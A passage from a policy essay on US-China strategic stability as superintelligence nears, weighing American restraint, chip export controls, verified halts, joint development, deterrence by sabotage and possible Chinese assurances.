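Reassurance can backfire in the same example. Suppose Washington announces strict new rules for AI weapons and persuades the leader that its chance of hostile use is 60% instead of 70%. If the announcement also convinces him that such weapons are close, and raises each of the other two figures to 80%, the overall chance rises from 34% to 38%. General rules on the use of force, or rules that companies already have commercial reasons to adopt, would probably carry less of this risk.

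The doubts seem strong at present. Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives one country complete dominance. He adds that, by most accounts, Chinese experts also expect a gradual contest. Washington would therefore find it easiest to reassure Beijing now, when Beijing is least worried. If it waited for a frightening breakthrough, it would have to persuade leaders who had just become surer of two of the three points.

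### Would restraint reward China, and would China notice?

Patell and Guest argue that restraint is meant to benefit the United States, because a war with China would be extremely costly even if America won. This is their answer to Americans who will object that Washington should not make concessions to an adversary. Restraint requires only that Washington value avoiding that war more than keeping the ability to trample China. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to improve its chances of winning a nuclear war.

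This is a good answer to the complaint that China would benefit, but a less complete answer to the fear that China would ask for more. Patell and Guest themselves say it is an open question how to stop an adversary from using credible commitments to extract unreasonable ones. If Beijing learned that hinting at sabotage produced American promises, it might hint more often. Limiting the promise to survival and making it before any threat would each help.

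The Pentagon's 2026 National Defense Strategy says that "a decent peace, on terms favorable to Americans" is possible and that China could accept it. Hawks reject this. The National Institute for Public Policy believes China wants to overturn the existing order, so it says the claim is made "quite without substance". Chinese readers can follow that argument too, and it gives them a reason to worry about what a later administration would believe.

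Because of the chip controls, Beijing could also reasonably doubt a promise of future restraint from a government that is working to widen its lead today. Xiao (2025), in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, writes that mistrust over the controls and similar measures has severely narrowed the room for dialogue. Terry Cooke's essay in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Balancing Acts* (2025) treats the semiconductor dispute as a case of inconsistent signalling.

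The two policies are compatible in principle, since a government can want to stay ahead of a rival without wanting to destroy it. But the controls make both parts of Beijing's fear worse, because they raise the chance that the United States gets a decisive advantage first, and suspicious leaders will take them as a sign of how Washington would behave afterwards.

Unlike the other signals, relaxing the chip controls would make China safer whether or not the US government had good intentions, because that government would have a smaller lead to abuse. It would not prove good intentions, since an aggressive government might also sell China chips if that were the only way to prevent a war. It would also make China a stronger rival, which the United States has so far accepted only for chips less advanced than its best.

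An easier step would be for the United States to promise not to expand the controls. Xiao asks both countries to define the areas that are off limits for security reasons and then stop expanding them. The remote-access rule expanded the controls instead.

### The alternatives

Patell and Guest don't claim that restraint is the best policy, only that governments should weigh it against the others. The main options ask different things of the two countries:

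| Approach | What Washington gives up | What Beijing has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint after gaining an advantage | Freedom to strike first | What American leaders and their AI would do |
| A balance of capabilities | A large lead | How far ahead American AI is |
| A verified mutual halt | Superintelligence, for as long as the halt lasts | That no secret project exists |
| Joint development | Sole control | Who really runs the shared project |
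| Deterrence without reassurance | Little | Whether it could still disrupt American AI |

With a balance of capabilities, China would not have to trust American intentions, because the United States would never be strong enough to overpower it. But the two governments would have to find a way to measure the balance, and an unexpected research advance could upset it before anyone had time to react. Anthropic aims for an "overwhelming" advantage and Amodei wants a wider lead before negotiating, and both goals would make capabilities less balanced.

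A halt would be hard to inspect for some of the same reasons as a foreclosure guarantee. It would be easier in one respect, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use more reliably than they can predict what a model will refuse to do. It would also bind both countries' laboratories, so Chinese officials could not easily call it an unequal treaty. *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation*, a forum proposal, recommends reaching such cooperation through achievable milestones that become more demanding. The first milestone would have to be modest, because China has resisted foreign inspectors even under treaties it signed.

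Joint development would require even more trust. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* proposes an international organisation to control computing power, in which every member could monitor and halt dangerous projects. If it worked, neither country would have to fear that the other would finish first. But each would worry that the other might copy the shared system and leave, and any member could use its power to stop projects for blackmail. No government has yet proposed anything close to it.

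Supporters of deterrence by sabotage put very little trust in promises of restraint. Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defend the idea in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, and claim that states "cannot trust" rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja never consider whether a state could deliberately build that trust.

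Even deterrence requires reassurance. If China threatened to sabotage American AI unless the United States slowed down, Washington would comply only if it believed that doing so would keep its laboratories safe. For the threat to work, China would also need to see what those laboratories were doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that this is a bigger problem than the idea's inventors admit. Delaney notes that people who favour deterrence might even want American companies to avoid the highest level of security, so that rivals could observe their work. Such a choice would be hard to reconcile with the campaign against Chinese theft and distillation.

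Two RAND proposals emphasise surviving the transition. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI projects. He admits that there is too little trust to rely on promises alone, so he would also disperse and harden data centres and protect each side's ability to retaliate. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over trying to win the race or slow it down. Hardening American data centres would make a Chinese attack less likely to work and so less tempting. But it would also take away a means China might have counted on to stop an American breakthrough, so it would reassure Washington more than Beijing.

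"Restraint" has another meaning in American foreign policy. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, by Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen, uses it for a strategy of fewer military commitments abroad and more attention to the economy. They don't regard China's pursuit of AI power as an existential threat and would rely less on punitive trade measures, which Beijing would welcome. They also expect AI to let the Pentagon replace soldiers with drones, a change Beijing would not welcome.

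A balance or a halt deals with the danger before either country has an overwhelming advantage, so it requires less faith in what leaders will do with one. Restraint is more useful as a precaution in case those efforts fail or never start. Some forms of restraint, such as the changes to war powers, need no agreement with China and could accompany any of the other approaches.

### What China wants, and what it could offer

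No Chinese response to Patell and Guest's proposals has come to light, though one could exist in Chinese that foreign readers haven't noticed. Chinese scholars who write about related questions mostly want shared rules and regular contact instead, and say little about how the United States could bind itself.

*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) was written for a Tsinghua University centre that has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security with Brookings since 2019. In it, Sun Chenghao suggests persuading Britain, France and Russia to accept the 2024 principle that humans must control nuclear weapons, and extending it to other weapons important for deterrence. He regards a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems as unrealistic and would seek agreed limits at each stage of a decision to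 use nuclear weapons. He also thinks openness about nuclear forces will be difficult for some time, because neither side can easily verify or trust the other's claims. That caution would be a serious obstacle to shields and foreclosure guarantees, which need far more openness.

Washington would need reassurance too. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* argues that the United States might itself threaten sabotage if China were about to reach self-improving superintelligence first. Patell and Guest leave adapting their ideas to other countries for later research, but some of the adaptations are fairly clear.

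China could promise never to strike first with weapons derived from AI, as it has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. But China has no independent legislature, court or press to hold Xi to his word. The penalty for breaking the promise would have to come mostly from abroad, and a dominant China could ignore it. China's intentions could also change under a new leader. Xi has no fixed date for leaving office and no public successor, so Washington would know even less about China's next leader than Beijing knows about America's.

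Chinese laboratories could also train their models to respect sovereignty. They publish many of their models openly, so American researchers can inspect them directly, but anyone with the weights, including the Chinese army, can also retrain the models to drop that rule. Publishing safety tests would be easier and would at least address Anthropic's complaint that few Chinese companies do so.

Withdrawing the hackers whom American agencies accuse of hiding in power and water networks would be more convincing than any of these, because China would give up a real military option. But Beijing could hardly announce that it was leaving networks it denies having entered. If it withdrew quietly, American defenders might notice that known intrusions had stopped, but they would not know whether others remained.

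The Cold War offers some precedents for rivals reassuring each other at the same time. The Toda Peace Institute's *Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations* recalls that Washington and Moscow exchanged information and signalled mutual restraint while they remained enemies. Washington and Beijing could start the same way, by telling each other in advance about major tests of AI weapons or agreeing not to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems.

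The dispute over Taiwan limits what China can credibly offer, and it also complicates the American rule on sovereignty. Beijing will not promise to refrain from using force against an island it considers its own, and it would probably say that a pledge about other countries didn't cover Taiwan. Washington could believe every other Chinese assurance and still expect to face Chinese AI weapons in a war over Taiwan.
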